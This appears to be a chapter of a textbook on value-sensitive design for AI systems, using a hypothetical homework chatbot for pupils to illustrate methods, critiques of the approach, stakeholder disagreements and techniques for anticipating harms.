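The procedure described so far would suit almost any technology, but Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) argue in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* that it is harder to apply to machine learning, because a system can acquire properties that its designers neither intended nor foresaw.

In one hypothetical example, a tax office trains a neural network to pick out tax returns for closer inspection. Its designers value freedom from bias, so they leave out ethnicity and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The network may still learn bias from unrepresentative examples or from the past decisions of civil servants whom it learns to imitate. Even if the designers deal with those sources too, the network could behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote. Such a bias is emergent, because it arises from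 the learning, and opaque, because inspecting the network may not reveal it.

A requirement about which data to use might have been enough for a conventional program, but a learning system also needs requirements about what it does, and the team has to keep testing whether it meets them. For example, a conventional program would follow the study companion's hint rule every time, but a language model won't always show a hint first, so the requirement specifies 490 replies out of 500. If the supplier updates the model, that rate may change, and the team has to run the test again.

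Among other changes to the method, Umbrello and van de Poel take the norms in the middle level of the hierarchy partly from seven published principles for "AI for social good". One principle is that designers should state requirements that a test could prove false and should release the system in small steps. Another is that they should fit explanations to the people who receive them. Ready-made norms make a team less likely to overlook familiar AI problems, but the team still has to work out what "situational fairness", another of the seven, means for homework.

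They also separate values to promote from values to respect. A promoted value is a good that the product should bring about, which the team writes as a criterion to meet as far as possible. They suggest drawing these values from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. A respected value sets a limit that any acceptable design must stay within. For AI, they start with four values from a European Union expert group: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means people can understand how the system works and someone is accountable for it. Other values come from the product's setting and its stakeholders.

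For the study companion, learning is the obvious value to promote. The team would prefer the version whose users do best in tests taken without it. Privacy would be a value to respect, perhaps through a requirement that no teacher can open a pupil's conversations. The team could not then weaken this requirement to improve marks, as it could if it weighed privacy against learning.

This distinction is useful, but it does not remove conflicts. If the team adopts two absolute boundaries, that no adult learns what a pupil wrote and that a counsellor hears of every emergency, no design can satisfy both, so the team has to redefine one of them. Sorting the values also takes judgement, because the same value can fit either category. The hint rule treats autonomy as a boundary, while a feature that taught pupils to plan their own revision would promote it.

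The final adaptation extends the design process over the system's whole life. A team analyses the setting, identifies values, writes requirements and builds prototypes, then monitors the system after release and repeats the cycle when it finds a problem. Monitoring can also show that people's values have changed.

Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate the process with Corona Datenspende, an app that Germany's public health institute launched in April 2020. They treat it as a contact-tracing app, although they describe it as collecting volunteers' postcodes and health readings such as heart rate and sleep. They start with the value of preventing harm, translate it into norms of privacy and fairness, and then translate those norms into technical requirements. Developers can address some of the privacy concerns with pseudonyms, local storage and automatic deletion.

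Effects on behaviour are harder to handle. In the Netherlands, sixty scientists and other experts warned that a tracing app could give people a false sense of security, which could lead them to keep less distance and cause infections to rise. Umbrello and van de Poel doubt that anyone can predict such effects reliably without watching people use a prototype. They recommend trials of increasing size, much like those for new drugs. Their analysis came after the app's launch, so it shows how the steps fit together but offers no evidence that following them would have led to a better app.

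### Making the translation less subjective

Cociancig and Heuer keep the original method intact and try to make its steps more explicit. They recommend starting with conceptual work because the other steps build on it. Before that, the team should state its own values in a report and declare any ethical theory it relies on.

In one proposed process for designing a psychotherapy chatbot, researchers list stakeholders in an internal workshop and interview users about their values. They then hold focus groups with another stakeholder group, such as psychotherapists, about features that may cause conflict, including personalisation, data storage and the chatbot's emotional responsiveness. They use the results to build a prototype, compare it with an existing psychotherapy chatbot, revise it and repeat the process.

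The comparison matters most for requirements. Cociancig and Heuer regard the translation of values into requirements as subjective, and want teams to replace it with more reliable methods or at least use those methods to check it. A team can compare its design with similar systems or show people mock-ups. For example, the study companion's team could draw one screen with the solution button visible from the start and another where it appears after three attempts, then ask pupils and teachers which leaves the pupil in charge. If both groups think the second screen is a punishment, the team has probably turned autonomy into the wrong requirement.

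When values still conflict, the method's developers suggest focusing on an action that everyone can share or waiting for a consensus, according to Cociancig and Heuer. Waiting is easiest at the ideation stage. Cociancig and Heuer also point out that researchers use much the same process for all kinds of AI, from language systems to military drones, and could adapt it more closely to how each system behaves. Their own process is a proposal, which the psychotherapy chatbot only illustrates.

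### Toolkits for teams without an ethicist

Many teams will encounter these ideas, if at all, through a deck of cards or a website. In *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) examined whether existing ethics toolkits for AI developers contain the values of value-sensitive design. They selected two from more than 60 toolkits, a set of online cards from Nokia and MIT's AI Blindspots cards. They then ran four two-and-a-half-hour online workshops with 17 early-career AI researchers, 16 of them students.

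The participants matched the standard list of values from value-sensitive design to Nokia's cards, first alone and then together until they agreed. Sadek and colleagues report that these values align closely with those common in responsible AI, such as fairness and accountability. However, the groups were told to reach a consensus, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if participants had made the same choices independently.

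The workshops also suggested what makes a toolkit useful. Examples and case studies helped participants learn, open-ended questions affected whether they worked together or alone, and being able to move back and forth through a toolkit helped them iterate. The study's six guidelines include making toolkits easier to act on and helping teams build shared knowledge. Participants had only half an hour to brainstorm with each toolkit, so the study provides little evidence about how a product team with a deadline would use one.

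The AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit, which Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues built for designers at the ideation stage, has three parts. The first is a library that explains eight things AI can do: act, compare, detect, discover, estimate, forecast, generate and identify. The second is a set of 24 cards that connect values with harms. Fourteen cover values a design should enable and ten cover values it should safeguard, a division inspired by Umbrello and van de Poel's distinction between promoting and respecting values. The third is a map with two axes. Designers put one card on each axis and place their product ideas between them, which makes the trade-offs in each idea harder to ignore.

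The researchers first surveyed 30 designers, who watched videos of an early version without the map and rated it on seven-point scales. The average rating was 6.47 for usefulness and 5.57 for likelihood of adopting it. The cards in that version had sliders for scoring a product idea on each value, and 21 designers questioned the sliders. One asked what the difference was between a 5 and a 6 on trust, a difficulty that also arises in optimising. The researchers removed the sliders, added the map and moved the toolkit into FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use.

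Twelve other designers then spent about 45 minutes each using the new version. Six of them worked on AI for students' well-being and academic success, a brief close to the study companion. One had sketched a feature that suggested breaks when it detected stress. After putting the autonomy card beside one for creativity support, the designer realised that the feature took a choice away from the student, and restructured the idea. Another designer, prompted by a card, moved down the value hierarchy from "trustworthiness" to clear data policies, audit trails and user controls, which an engineer can build.

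Designers who used the harm cards within the first ten minutes made an average of 3.26 substantial revisions, compared with 1.84 for those who used them later. This is weak evidence that early warnings cause more rethinking, because the designers could move freely between the parts of the toolkit, and those who turned to harms early may have been more willing to revise anyway. The averages must also be based on something other than a simple count per person, since whole-number counts from groups within a sample of 12 cannot produce either figure.

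The survey measured designers' perceptions, and the sessions added their explanations and the changes they made to their sketches. No comparison group worked without the toolkit, and nobody built the ideas or tried them with students, so the revisions may have made the ideas better or worse.

### The trouble with designing around one value

A companion study suggests why a team should consider several values together. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) asked 18 designers to invent an AI tool for other designers. Each chose one value from a list of ten and had 20 minutes to develop an idea around it using a generative AI tool such as ChatGPT.

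Efficiency was the most commonly chosen value. The researchers think the tools encouraged this, since generative AI readily produces ideas for automating work. In 13 of the 18 sessions, the researchers saw designers accept suggestions too early because they sounded technically expert and seemed to fit the chosen value.

The finished sketches did not show some of the conflicts between values. One designer chose sustainability and drew a system that would assess the environmental record of products. It would probably need continuous data collection and repeated retraining, but the sketch did not address the computing involved. Another chose efficiency and automated the transfer of work between devices, with no visible point where a person could check it. A third chose autonomy, but the sketch did not protect it, because the tool automatically judged whether design elements met an organisation's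 standards and had no visible way to override it.

The researchers identified these conflicts from the sketches and do not claim that the designers were unaware of them. The designers also had only twenty minutes, and no comparison group worked with several values. Still, the designers were better at noticing that something was wrong than at describing what success would look like. One felt that the AI's suggestions were creating "the appearance of choice without real agency". A team can therefore ask what would violate a value before it tries to define what would fulfil it.

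The study companion's hint rule came from autonomy alone, so it needs the same scrutiny. Pupils who read slowly or work in a second language may need much longer to get through the hints, which is a fairness problem. The solution button also creates a privacy problem, because the system could record every time a pupil gives up and asks for the answer, and a suspicious teacher would want to see that record. The team could add two requirements: pupils can have hints read aloud or translated, and the company keeps no record of who pressed the button.

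## Whose values count, and who may settle a disagreement?

Suppose the study companion's team has interviewed everyone on its list, and parents still want to read the conversations while teenagers want to keep them private. The team knows what each group wants, but not which group it should follow. Since at least 2007, critics have argued that value-sensitive design gives a team too little help with this decision.

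### From what people want to what is right

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits made the best-known version of this criticism in 2011. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An empirical investigation shows what stakeholders consider important.
2. What people consider important may differ from what they should consider important.
3. Value-sensitive design has no ethical theory that would take a team from the first to the second.
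4. So a team that simply follows its stakeholders' values treats a fact about their wishes as a moral conclusion.

She calls this the naturalistic fallacy, a term the philosopher G. E. Moore used to criticize attempts to define "good" in terms of natural facts. The mistake she describes is closer to the one David Hume identified, deriving an "ought" from an "is" alone, but the argument holds whichever name is used.

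The method's developers accept that facts do not imply values, citing Moore in a passage reprinted in Friedman and Hendry's *Value Sensitive Design* (2019). They then add that values "depend substantively on the interests and desires of human beings". Manders-Huits thinks this describes what people happen to value, which is sociology rather than ethics.

The same passage includes morning tea and a walk in the woods among the things people value. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* therefore proposes that teams first identify which values are moral, meaning that they override others. Costs and user satisfaction would then count only as factors in a trade-off. This would distinguish tea from privacy, but it would not help with the disagreement between the parents and teenagers, since moral values support both sides.

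Manders-Huits also doubts that surveys can show what people value. She imagines an online system that advises patients with aneurysms without showing them how it reached its advice or what other treatments exist. If many patients say it threatens their autonomy, they may have misunderstood the system, they may mean different things by "autonomy", or they may change their minds after using it. She wants discussions in which people give and examine reasons.

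Her conclusion is too strong if it covers every use of stakeholders' views. If a pupil would be miserable knowing that her mother reads her messages, that is a fact about the pupil, but under almost every moral theory, misery is a reason against a feature. The team needs only the modest extra premise that distress matters. The criticism is much more damaging when a team decides by counting how many stakeholders hold each view, or when it has to rank one group's reasons above another's. The team then relies on a further premise, perhaps that the majority decides or that the paying customer does, which it may never have stated or defended.

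### Lists, universal values and the designer's voice

Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche raised a different objection in 2009, that starting from a fixed list of values gives special standing to whatever is on it. A team that arrives with "privacy" and "autonomy" will tend to sort people's remarks under those headings and may miss what matters locally. For example, a girl might think keeping secrets from her mother is disloyal, but loyalty is not on the list described earlier. Le Dantec and his colleagues wanted teams to learn first how people express values in their own lives.

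Friedman and Hendry concede part of this, acknowledging that many of the listed values come from two Western traditions of moral philosophy, one concerned with duties and rights and the other with consequences. But they think having no list would also be a problem, because each team would have to start from nothing. They also correct a misreading by Le Dantec and his colleagues, who thought a team had to start with conceptual work.

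That correction answers the objection more in principle than in practice. Cociancig and Heuer found that AI studies often begin with conceptual work, and that most studies that identify values at this stage take them from the literature. Some researchers then check these values with stakeholders in interviews or workshops. This helps, but people may respond differently to a ready-made list than to an open question.

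In *Next steps for value sensitive design* (2012), Borning, who helped to develop the method, and Muller argue that its theory and presentation claim too much, and that this has discouraged people from adopting it. They criticise, among other things, the developers' claim that some values are universal but are expressed differently in different cultures. Manders-Huits thinks this claim only shifts the problem to how each culture interprets a value. Every culture may endorse human dignity, but if one takes it to require equal treatment and another uses it to keep women subordinate, they have little of that value in common.

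Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, add that even proving a value universal would not show that people should hold it, or how to rank it against another. In the dispute over the companion, for example, parents and teenagers could all value both privacy and safety and still disagree about the reading screen.

Critics of the claim that some values are universal have largely won the argument. Cociancig and Heuer trace how the developers of value-sensitive design moved from vague openness in the early 2000s to confidence that some values are universal, and then to Friedman and Hendry's statement that the method has no definitive answer.

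Borning and Muller's other main complaint is that researchers often describe values and trade-offs as if nobody in particular had chosen them, and so claim more authority and impartiality than they have. They want publications to make clear what participants said and where the researchers' own views enter. Friedman and Hendry report that papers now often include a section on the "researcher stance". For the companion, such a section might disclose that two members of the team used to teach. Readers could then look for a bias towards schools, but the disclosure would not remove it.

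### Adding an ethical theory

Jacobs and Huldtgren accept most of Manders-Huits's argument and try to repair step 3. They want a team to name an ethical theory at the start and follow it throughout, and they compare three kinds of theory.

A top-down theory applies one general principle, such as producing the greatest happiness, to every case, but the principle is often too abstract to determine which design to choose. A bottom-up approach compares the new case with settled ones. For example, one person might say that a parent reading the child's conversations is like a parent reading a diary, while another might say it is more like asking a teacher how the child is getting on. To choose between these comparisons, the team needs a principle about which similarities matter, and bottom-up reasoning was supposed to avoid such principles.

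Jacobs and Huldtgren therefore prefer mid-level principles, such as respect for autonomy in medical ethics. A team must follow each principle unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger obligation. The team makes the principle specific by working out who must do what, when and how. People who disagree about the foundations of ethics can often agree on such principles. For instance, a utilitarian and a follower of Kant may both want researchers to respect the autonomy of the people they study. The principles should also be simple enough for a designer without philosophical training to use.

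This reply answers the objection about "is" and "ought", because the principles supply the missing moral premise. It also helps with the problem of the designer's voice, since outsiders can challenge a theory that the team has named. It helps less with conflicts, and Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge the criticism that people specify and rank mid-level principles differently, with no clear way to justify a choice between them. Jacobs and Huldtgren also let each team choose its theory, so a company could pick one that favours its customers. Naming the theory before the interviews would make that harder.

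One of their candidates is the capability approach, which judges an arrangement by what people are actually able to do and be. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* builds on it to address designers' unfounded moral authority, unquestioned stakeholder values and unjustified trade-offs. Proponents of the approach also disagree about whether to use a fixed list. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wants a definite list of capabilities in every country's constitution, while the economist Amartya Sen, on a common reading, would let each group choose and weigh its own.

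Cenci and Cawthorne (2020), in *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, side with Sen. They argue that designers and funders often choose values on other people's behalf or take them from a ready-made framework, and that neither is acceptable in a democracy. They want as many interested people as possible to choose and rank the values through public debate. As an example, they worked out which values its makers had built into a drone that carried medical supplies and blood samples between the Peruvian city of Pucallpa and a remote Amazon village, and then redesigned it. The case illustrates the problem but does not test whether public deliberation would have produced a better drone.

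This kind of procedural approach answers the objection to fixed lists better than mid-level principles do. It can also be defended against Manders-Huits's criticism, because people in a real debate have to justify their wishes and may revise them. However, it still needs the moral premise that agreement reached in this way deserves respect.

The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven has recommended a third approach for information technology, reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous. A person starts with general principles and firm judgements about particular cases. Where these conflict, the person revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until they fit together. Any value or stakeholder's first opinion can be revised. The weakness is that a parent and a teenager may each reason carefully, reach a consistent set of beliefs and still disagree.

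Friedman and Hendry prefer to leave the choice of ethical theory to each project. Aimee van Wynsberghe, for example, used the ethics of care to assess care robots, while Mary Cummings used just war theory in designing a control interface for missiles. Friedman and Hendry still think the method nudges designers towards well-being, dignity and justice through four commitments: to focus on ethics when defining values, to consider indirect as well as direct stakeholders, to address value tensions, and to attend to how technology and society change together.

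Their answer shows that the method is compatible with ethical theory, and it keeps a design team from pretending to settle moral philosophy. But a team could keep all four commitments and still let the school overrule the pupils without explaining why. A nudge does not provide the justification Manders-Huits asked for.

### When people still disagree

Discussion can clear up misunderstandings, but some disagreements will remain. How a team should interpret them depends partly on what it thinks moral claims are.

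A moral realist believes that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If parents say they are entitled to read the conversations and teenagers deny it, at least one side is wrong, and they can't find out which by voting. The realist would look for neglected arguments and sources of bias, such as parents' fear or the company's wish to please schools. The team still needs a way to decide, because it can believe there is a right answer without knowing what it is.

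A relativist thinks that moral claims are true only relative to some moral framework. A family should have no secrets under one framework, but a sixteen-year-old is owed a private life under another. Each side may be right by its own standards, so the team cannot tell either group that it is simply mistaken. It can only point out inconsistencies, such as when a father demands his daughter's messages but thinks his own parents were wrong to open his letters. Relativism does not oblige the team to follow local custom, because "everyone should respect local custom" is itself a universal claim. There may also be no agreed custom to follow, since members of the same family may disagree.

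For a proceduralist, a decision gets its authority from how people reached it. Those affected must have been able to take part, understand the choice, speak freely and hear answers to their objections. They must also have accepted a rule for breaking a deadlock before they knew whom it would favour. The losing side then has a reason to accept the result, even if it still thinks the result is wrong.

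A fair procedure can produce a cruel result. A proceduralist can exempt some rights from a vote, but must then defend those rights on grounds other than procedure. Somebody also has to decide whom to invite before the procedure begins, so the procedure cannot determine its own first participants.

The proceduralist's answer is the most useful to a product team, which has a deadline and no agreed moral theory. Realists and relativists can also accept a fair procedure as a practical way to decide. But the answer is only as good as the procedure, which depends heavily on who controls it.

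### Who is invited, and who can refuse?

Friedman and Hendry acknowledge that value-sensitive design has not explicitly addressed differences in power. Researchers themselves have considerable power because they choose whom to interview, what to ask and which remarks count as findings. Manders-Huits suggests putting a "values advocate" on the design team to question these choices, including decisions to leave people out. The advocate may find it hard to press an unwelcome point if the company can fire them.

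People also differ in their power to refuse. A school can decline to renew its contract with the study companion's company. A pupil can delete the app, but her marks may suffer if her teacher sets homework on it. A classmate she describes in a conversation has nothing to delete. All three may receive the same questionnaire, but only the school's refusal is likely to worry the company. The rule of value dams and flows gives strong objectors something like a veto, but only while the team chooses to follow it.

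Consultation gives people no influence if the team has already made the decision. Suppose the company has signed contracts that promise parents a screen for reading conversations, and then interviews thirty pupils about privacy. The pupils might affect the wording on the screen, but not whether it exists. The company could still advertise that it "designed the product with young people". That may be worse than not asking them, because it makes their objections look like consent.

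Before interviewing anyone, the team should be able to name a decision that the answers could change. It should tell participants which decisions remain open, and afterwards explain why it accepted or rejected their objections. Friedman and Hendry consider a decision not to build a legitimate result of the design process. If the team rules this out beforehand, participants can discuss only what kind of study companion the team will build.

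### Turkopticon

People nobody consulted about a product can sometimes change it after release. *From design intentions to critical practice* (Pozzi and Tacq, 2024) describes how Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, promises workers flexibility but gives them no right to a minimum wage or the other benefits of a regular employment contract.

Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, researchers outside Amazon, built a tool called Turkopticon in response. It adds workers' reviews to the Mechanical Turk site, so a worker can see how others rated the person offering a task before accepting it. It also helps workers contact each other and compare their experiences. Workers took part in the design, and when the tool attracted public attention, its makers asked them what they thought of how others described it.

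Pozzi and Tacq use the case to challenge the idea that designers can always build values in at the start. Many technologies have no clear starting point. The systems that score a patient's risk of opioid misuse, for example, developed from simpler record-keeping systems. A score may draw on a criminal record or a history of sexual assault, and a doctor may trust it over what the patient says. For such cases, Mark de Reuver and colleagues have proposed that a platform's provider keep checking whether the platform still serves the intended values. Pozzi and Tacq reply that this proposal is little help when the provider doesn't check, and they want methods that patients or workers can use themselves.

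Turkopticon shows that people with no formal say in a system can change how it works for them. Workers can use its reviews to avoid bad employers, but the reviews don't entitle them to a minimum wage. Amazon still sets the platform's rules, and workers had to live with the platform's faults before anyone could build a remedy.

For the study companion, the case suggests leaving pupils a way to act later. If each pupil could see a record of who had opened her conversations, pupils could compare these records and discover that staff at one school read far more conversations than staff at another. Without the records, each pupil would know only that her own teacher seemed unusually well informed.

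### Should parents be able to read the conversations?

Part of the disagreement between parents and teenagers is about facts. Parents who want to read the conversations for safety assume that reading would help them notice danger. But if pupils know that their parents are reading, some may take their worries to another chatbot, and the parents will notice less. A small trial could provide some evidence about this. Another part of the disagreement is moral, because teenagers could still think the loss of privacy too great even if reading did make a few pupils safer.

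Letting each family choose a setting for the companion would leave the decision to whoever controls that setting, probably the parent. A similar approach worked in UrbanSim, which let people select the indicators that reflected their own values, because one person's choice took nothing from anyone else.

Reflective equilibrium can narrow the dispute. Most people would probably agree that a parent should not read a seventeen-year-old's private thoughts about her sexuality, but that some adult should know if she is planning to kill herself. These judgements rule out both full parental access and complete secrecy. A better principle is that parents learn of serious danger but do not see the conversations. But if a pupil is in danger because her father hits her, an alert to her parents could make things worse, so the principle should change again to send the alert to a school counsellor first.

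To settle the remaining disagreement, the team could set up a panel of pupils, parents and counsellors, including some pupils who do not use the companion. It might agree beforehand that parents will get access to the text only if a majority of pupils and a majority of parents both support it. Either group could then block the change, leaving parents without access, so the team has to justify that default too.

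Privacy is the better default for the text of conversations. A parent cannot unread a conversation, and it may contain secrets about classmates who never agreed to have them shared. A missed emergency can't be undone either, so the alert should not depend on how the panel votes on letting parents read the text. The parents of a thirteen-year-old have a stronger case for access than those of a seventeen-year-old, and the panel may have to set an age cutoff between the two.

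## How do people imagine harms that have not yet happened?

A panel of pupils, parents and counsellors can weigh only the effects that somebody has thought of. Interviews bring up some effects, but people asked about a product that doesn't exist tend to name problems they already know. Researchers have therefore devised procedures for imagining harms, and in most of these, people tell a story about the product in use.

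### Value scenarios

Designers have long written scenarios, short stories about someone using a product, to work out what features it needs. Friedman and colleagues describe a broader version called the value scenario. The writer starts with a product idea and a first list of stakeholders and values, then writes a story of about a page. The writer considers direct and indirect stakeholders, key values, widespread use, indirect effects, long-term use, and effects on whole systems, though one story may stress some of these more than others. The team then picks out harms and value tensions from the story.

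For the project on monitoring teenagers' phones, researchers wrote roughly 20 of these stories before they studied any families. In "One Dad's Dilemma", a widower called Paul trusts his 14-year-old son, Ben. His colleague Betty boasts that her husband has secretly put an app called PhoneTracker on their daughter's phone, and she tells Paul that a parent who doesn't use such a tool is negligent. Paul is appalled, but he eventually installs it. He learns nothing bad about Ben but a lot about Ben's friend Jon, and wonders whether to tell Jon's parents. Then Ben catches him looking, and the two are never as close again.

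PhoneTracker never malfunctions. It harms Ben by doing what his father installed it to do, and it exposes Jon, whose parents know nothing about it. Betty's remark shows that once enough parents use the app, a parent who refuses looks careless. A table of stakeholders would probably not include this effect.

The people affected can also write the stories. In another project, researchers asked homeless young people how a mobile phone might keep them safe. One young woman wrote that a dangerous driver is less likely to stop for a hitchhiker who has a phone at her ear. A young man thought phones gave no protection, because someone who reports a crime to the police may get beaten up for it later. A designer with a secure home might not have thought of either point. Researchers later gave 11 such stories to people who were building paper models of a safer phone. Each person chose a story and recorded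 what they would change in response, or why they would change nothing.

### A scenario for the study companion

A value scenario for the study companion might read as follows.

> By March, nearly everyone in Leila's year has the companion. It explains photosynthesis correctly, gives hints before answers and keeps her conversations private. Her biology teacher used to start Mondays with the mistakes in the weekend's homework. There are hardly any now, so he starts with new material. Leila used to ring Hannah when she was stuck, and they would end up talking about other things. Neither has rung the other since November. When Leila says in class that she doesn't follow, the teacher kindly asks whether she has tried the companion. Omar, whose father won't let him have an account, has stopped putting up his hand.

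Leila's teacher no longer sees the mistakes that showed him what the class had misunderstood, and she and Hannah have lost their excuse for a phone call. Asking a question in class now suggests that a pupil has skipped a step. Omar suffers most from this, although his family refused the product. A list of system failures would miss these harms. It would include wrong explanations, answers without hints, leaked conversations, missed emergencies and outages, none of which happens to Leila.

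The team can respond to some of this while the companion is still an idea. For example, they could design it to send the teacher a weekly list, without names, of the points where the class got stuck. But the story is not evidence that any of it will happen, since the team could write an equally believable one in which Hannah, who never dared to ask anything, starts to understand biology and speak in class.

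Detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. If a scenario requires four events, and each has an even chance of happening once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has only a 1 in 16 chance. It is therefore better to check each step separately. For example, the team could ask teachers whose pupils already use chatbots whether homework still shows them what a class has misunderstood.

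### Brey's three levels

Philip Brey, a Dutch philosopher of technology, argues in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012) that uncertainty is a major problem for anticipatory ethics and that only methodologically sound forecasting can overcome it. His method, anticipatory technology ethics, therefore starts with forecasts of what people may build and how they may use it. One source of forecasts is the Delphi panel, which Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman describe in *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty* (2020). Experts fill in a questionnaire about the future, read a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The organisers then combine the results.

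In a second article, Brey (2012) applies the method to information technology. The analyst asks different ethical questions at each of three levels.

| Level | What the analyst examines | A question for the study companion |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Language models in general, whatever anyone builds with them | Will people confide in anything that converses fluently? |
| Artefact | A chatbot for teenagers that stores their conversations | Can a pupil who regrets a message at 14 get rid of it at 17? |
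| Application | A particular use in a particular setting | What if a head teacher searches the conversations to find out who started a fight? |

The analyst produces a list of ethical issues, an evaluation of each, and recommendations for designers or policymakers. The levels also give a product team some idea of what it can change. The team controls the artefact, and its contracts with schools can forbid some applications. If the problem is in the technology itself, the team may have to choose a different one or drop the idea.

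The analysis depends heavily on the forecast. Anyone making a forecast about homework software in early 2022 would probably have left out ChatGPT, which was released that November.

### When morals change too

Most scenarios judge a future product by present moral standards, but a product can change those standards. Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding developed techno-moral scenarios in 2010 to account for such changes. The writer first describes current moral views on a practice and how they arose. The writer then introduces the new technology, works out the arguments people would make for and against it, and imagines a plausible settlement. The next round starts from that settlement, so the finished scenario follows moral views through several future episodes.

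For the study companion, the first episode might be a dispute over whether parents may read conversations. Suppose it ends with most parents reading them. Ten years later, pupils who have never had a private conversation with a tutor may see nothing wrong with this, and a survey of their wishes would show no problem. The team would have to decide whether the harm had gone or people had stopped noticing it.

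Wildt and Schweizer use a more systematic technique, cross-impact balances, to find scenarios of value change. Analysts judge how strongly each possible development would encourage or hinder the others, then calculate which combinations are consistent. The researchers tried this on digital voice assistants and on gene drive organisms, which carry a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population. They found it helpful even when the values were hard to define precisely. The technique also makes each assumption explicit, so a critic can dispute one judgement without rejecting the whole scenario.

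### Exercises that fit into a meeting

Few product teams will commission a Delphi panel, but consequence scanning is a shorter exercise, published in 2019 by Doteveryone, a British think tank that has since closed. In a workshop, a team lists the intended and unintended consequences of a product idea or planned feature, then decides which to encourage and which to reduce. Participants also separate the consequences they can act on from those they can only influence and those they can only monitor. The study companion's team can act on how long conversations last, influence whether teachers make the product compulsory, and monitor whether schools employ fewer tutors. The workshop produces a list of actions, but its open-ended questions give little help to a team whose members all have similar lives.

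In Judgment Call, a card game that Stephanie Ballard, Karen Chappell and Kristen Kennedy presented in 2019, players take somebody else's position. The game combines value-sensitive design with design fiction, which means describing or making things from an imagined future as if they already existed. Each player receives a stakeholder, an ethical principle and a star rating, and writes a product review to match. A player who receives a homework-club assistant, fairness and two stars might complain that the only pupils who still come are the ones with broken phones. The group then discusses what the reviews suggest about the design. Players can criticise a manager's favourite idea more easily because they didn't choose the rating.

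In the Black Mirror Writers Room, an exercise Shamika Klassen and Casey Fiesler described in 2022, computing students invent an episode of *Black Mirror*, a television series mostly about technology with terrible consequences. They take an existing technology, imagine a later version and work out what it would do to people. They then outline the episode and discuss the ethical problems in it. Students may enjoy this more than filling in a risk form, but catastrophes make better drama, so the exercise may miss less dramatic harms, such as a teacher no longer seeing his pupils' mistakes.

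### An experiment with stories

In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether stories change which harms people think of. They collected 38 ideas for health AI from *Wired*, company descriptions and medical papers. A language model turned each idea into several situations, simulated the people involved and condensed the results into five-sentence stories. In one story, a system treats a construction worker's low step count as a sign of diabetes risk. His doctor orders unnecessary tests, ignoring his explanation that the job is strenuous.

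The researchers used the 38 ideas only as input to the story generator, and participants did not assess them all. The researchers recruited 45 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, and randomly assigned 15 to each of three groups. After a tutorial, everyone filled in part of a model card, a document that describes an AI system's purpose and limits, by writing at least two good and two bad uses of a system. One group started this task right after the tutorial. A second group first read one hopeful and one harmful story about one of three systems: a detector of emotion from facial video, a monitor for older people with dementia, or an app that estimates carbohydrates from photos of meals. The third group explored such stories in a discussion with experts simulated by a language model.

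Two people then sorted the harms into 17 types taken from the classification by Shelby and colleagues.

| | No story | Stories only | Stories and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms named | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types of harm named, out of 17 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Share in the three commonest types | 79% | 61% | 43% |
| Shannon entropy | 2.33 | 2.93 | 3.70 |

The three most common types of harm were damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and violations of privacy. Zhao and colleagues write in their summary that 79.1% of the answers from people without stories were about privacy and well-being, but that figure also includes loss of service. Privacy and well-being alone account for 55%.

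Shannon entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread across types. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the types, where *p* is the share of answers in each type. It is zero when every answer falls into one type. A value of 2.33 corresponds to about five equally common types, and 3.70 to about 13. The groups named similar numbers of harms, so they differed mainly in how varied those harms were.

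This is decent evidence that the stories and discussion broadened people's answers, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Seven of the discussion group's 17 types of harm appeared in only one or two answers, and the two people who sorted the harms into types agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers report very large t-statistics, including one of 686, but these come from comparing resampled versions of the data and cannot make up for having only 15 people in a group. The discussion group also had more time, and its members may have repeated harms that the simulated experts had mentioned.

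Even a large increase in breadth would not show that people had become more accurate. Somebody who names one absurd harm of each type gets the highest possible entropy, while somebody who names five privacy harms that all later occur gets zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess whether the harms were correct, severe or possible to act on. Nobody built the systems to see which harms would occur. Breadth is still useful at the ideation stage because a team cannot investigate a harm that nobody has mentioned, but it also gives the team more guesses to check.

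The researchers chose stories partly because they worry that software that automatically lists possible harms might lead people to rely on its judgement instead of their own. Participants in their method write their own answers, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a language model wrote the stories and played the experts.

### Asking the public

*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is a survey method for people without technical training. The researchers tried it on 295 people in the United States, whom they recruited online in roughly equal numbers from five ethnic categories and two age bands. The survey took a median of 25 minutes. It described an AI system much like current chatbots and a far more capable one five to ten years in the future. Participants listed tasks for both systems, then chose the one task they thought AI would change most.

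They described the benefits of using AI for that task, the harms if someone misused it, and the harms if it worked badly. They also said who would be most affected and rated the size of each effect. Then they imagined that nobody ever developed this use of AI and described the resulting harms and benefits. Finally, they decided whether anyone should develop it.

When participants considered misuse, 35% mentioned social or psychological harm, such as manipulation, and 33% mentioned economic harm. When they considered poor performance, 34% mentioned economic harm and 30% mentioned physical harm. A few expected people to lose trust in institutions such as medicine. Mun and colleagues see the public's list of harms as a complement to experts' lists. It is hard to say how much the public's list adds, because researchers sorted a quarter of the answers by hand and GPT-4 sorted the rest into the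 same categories.

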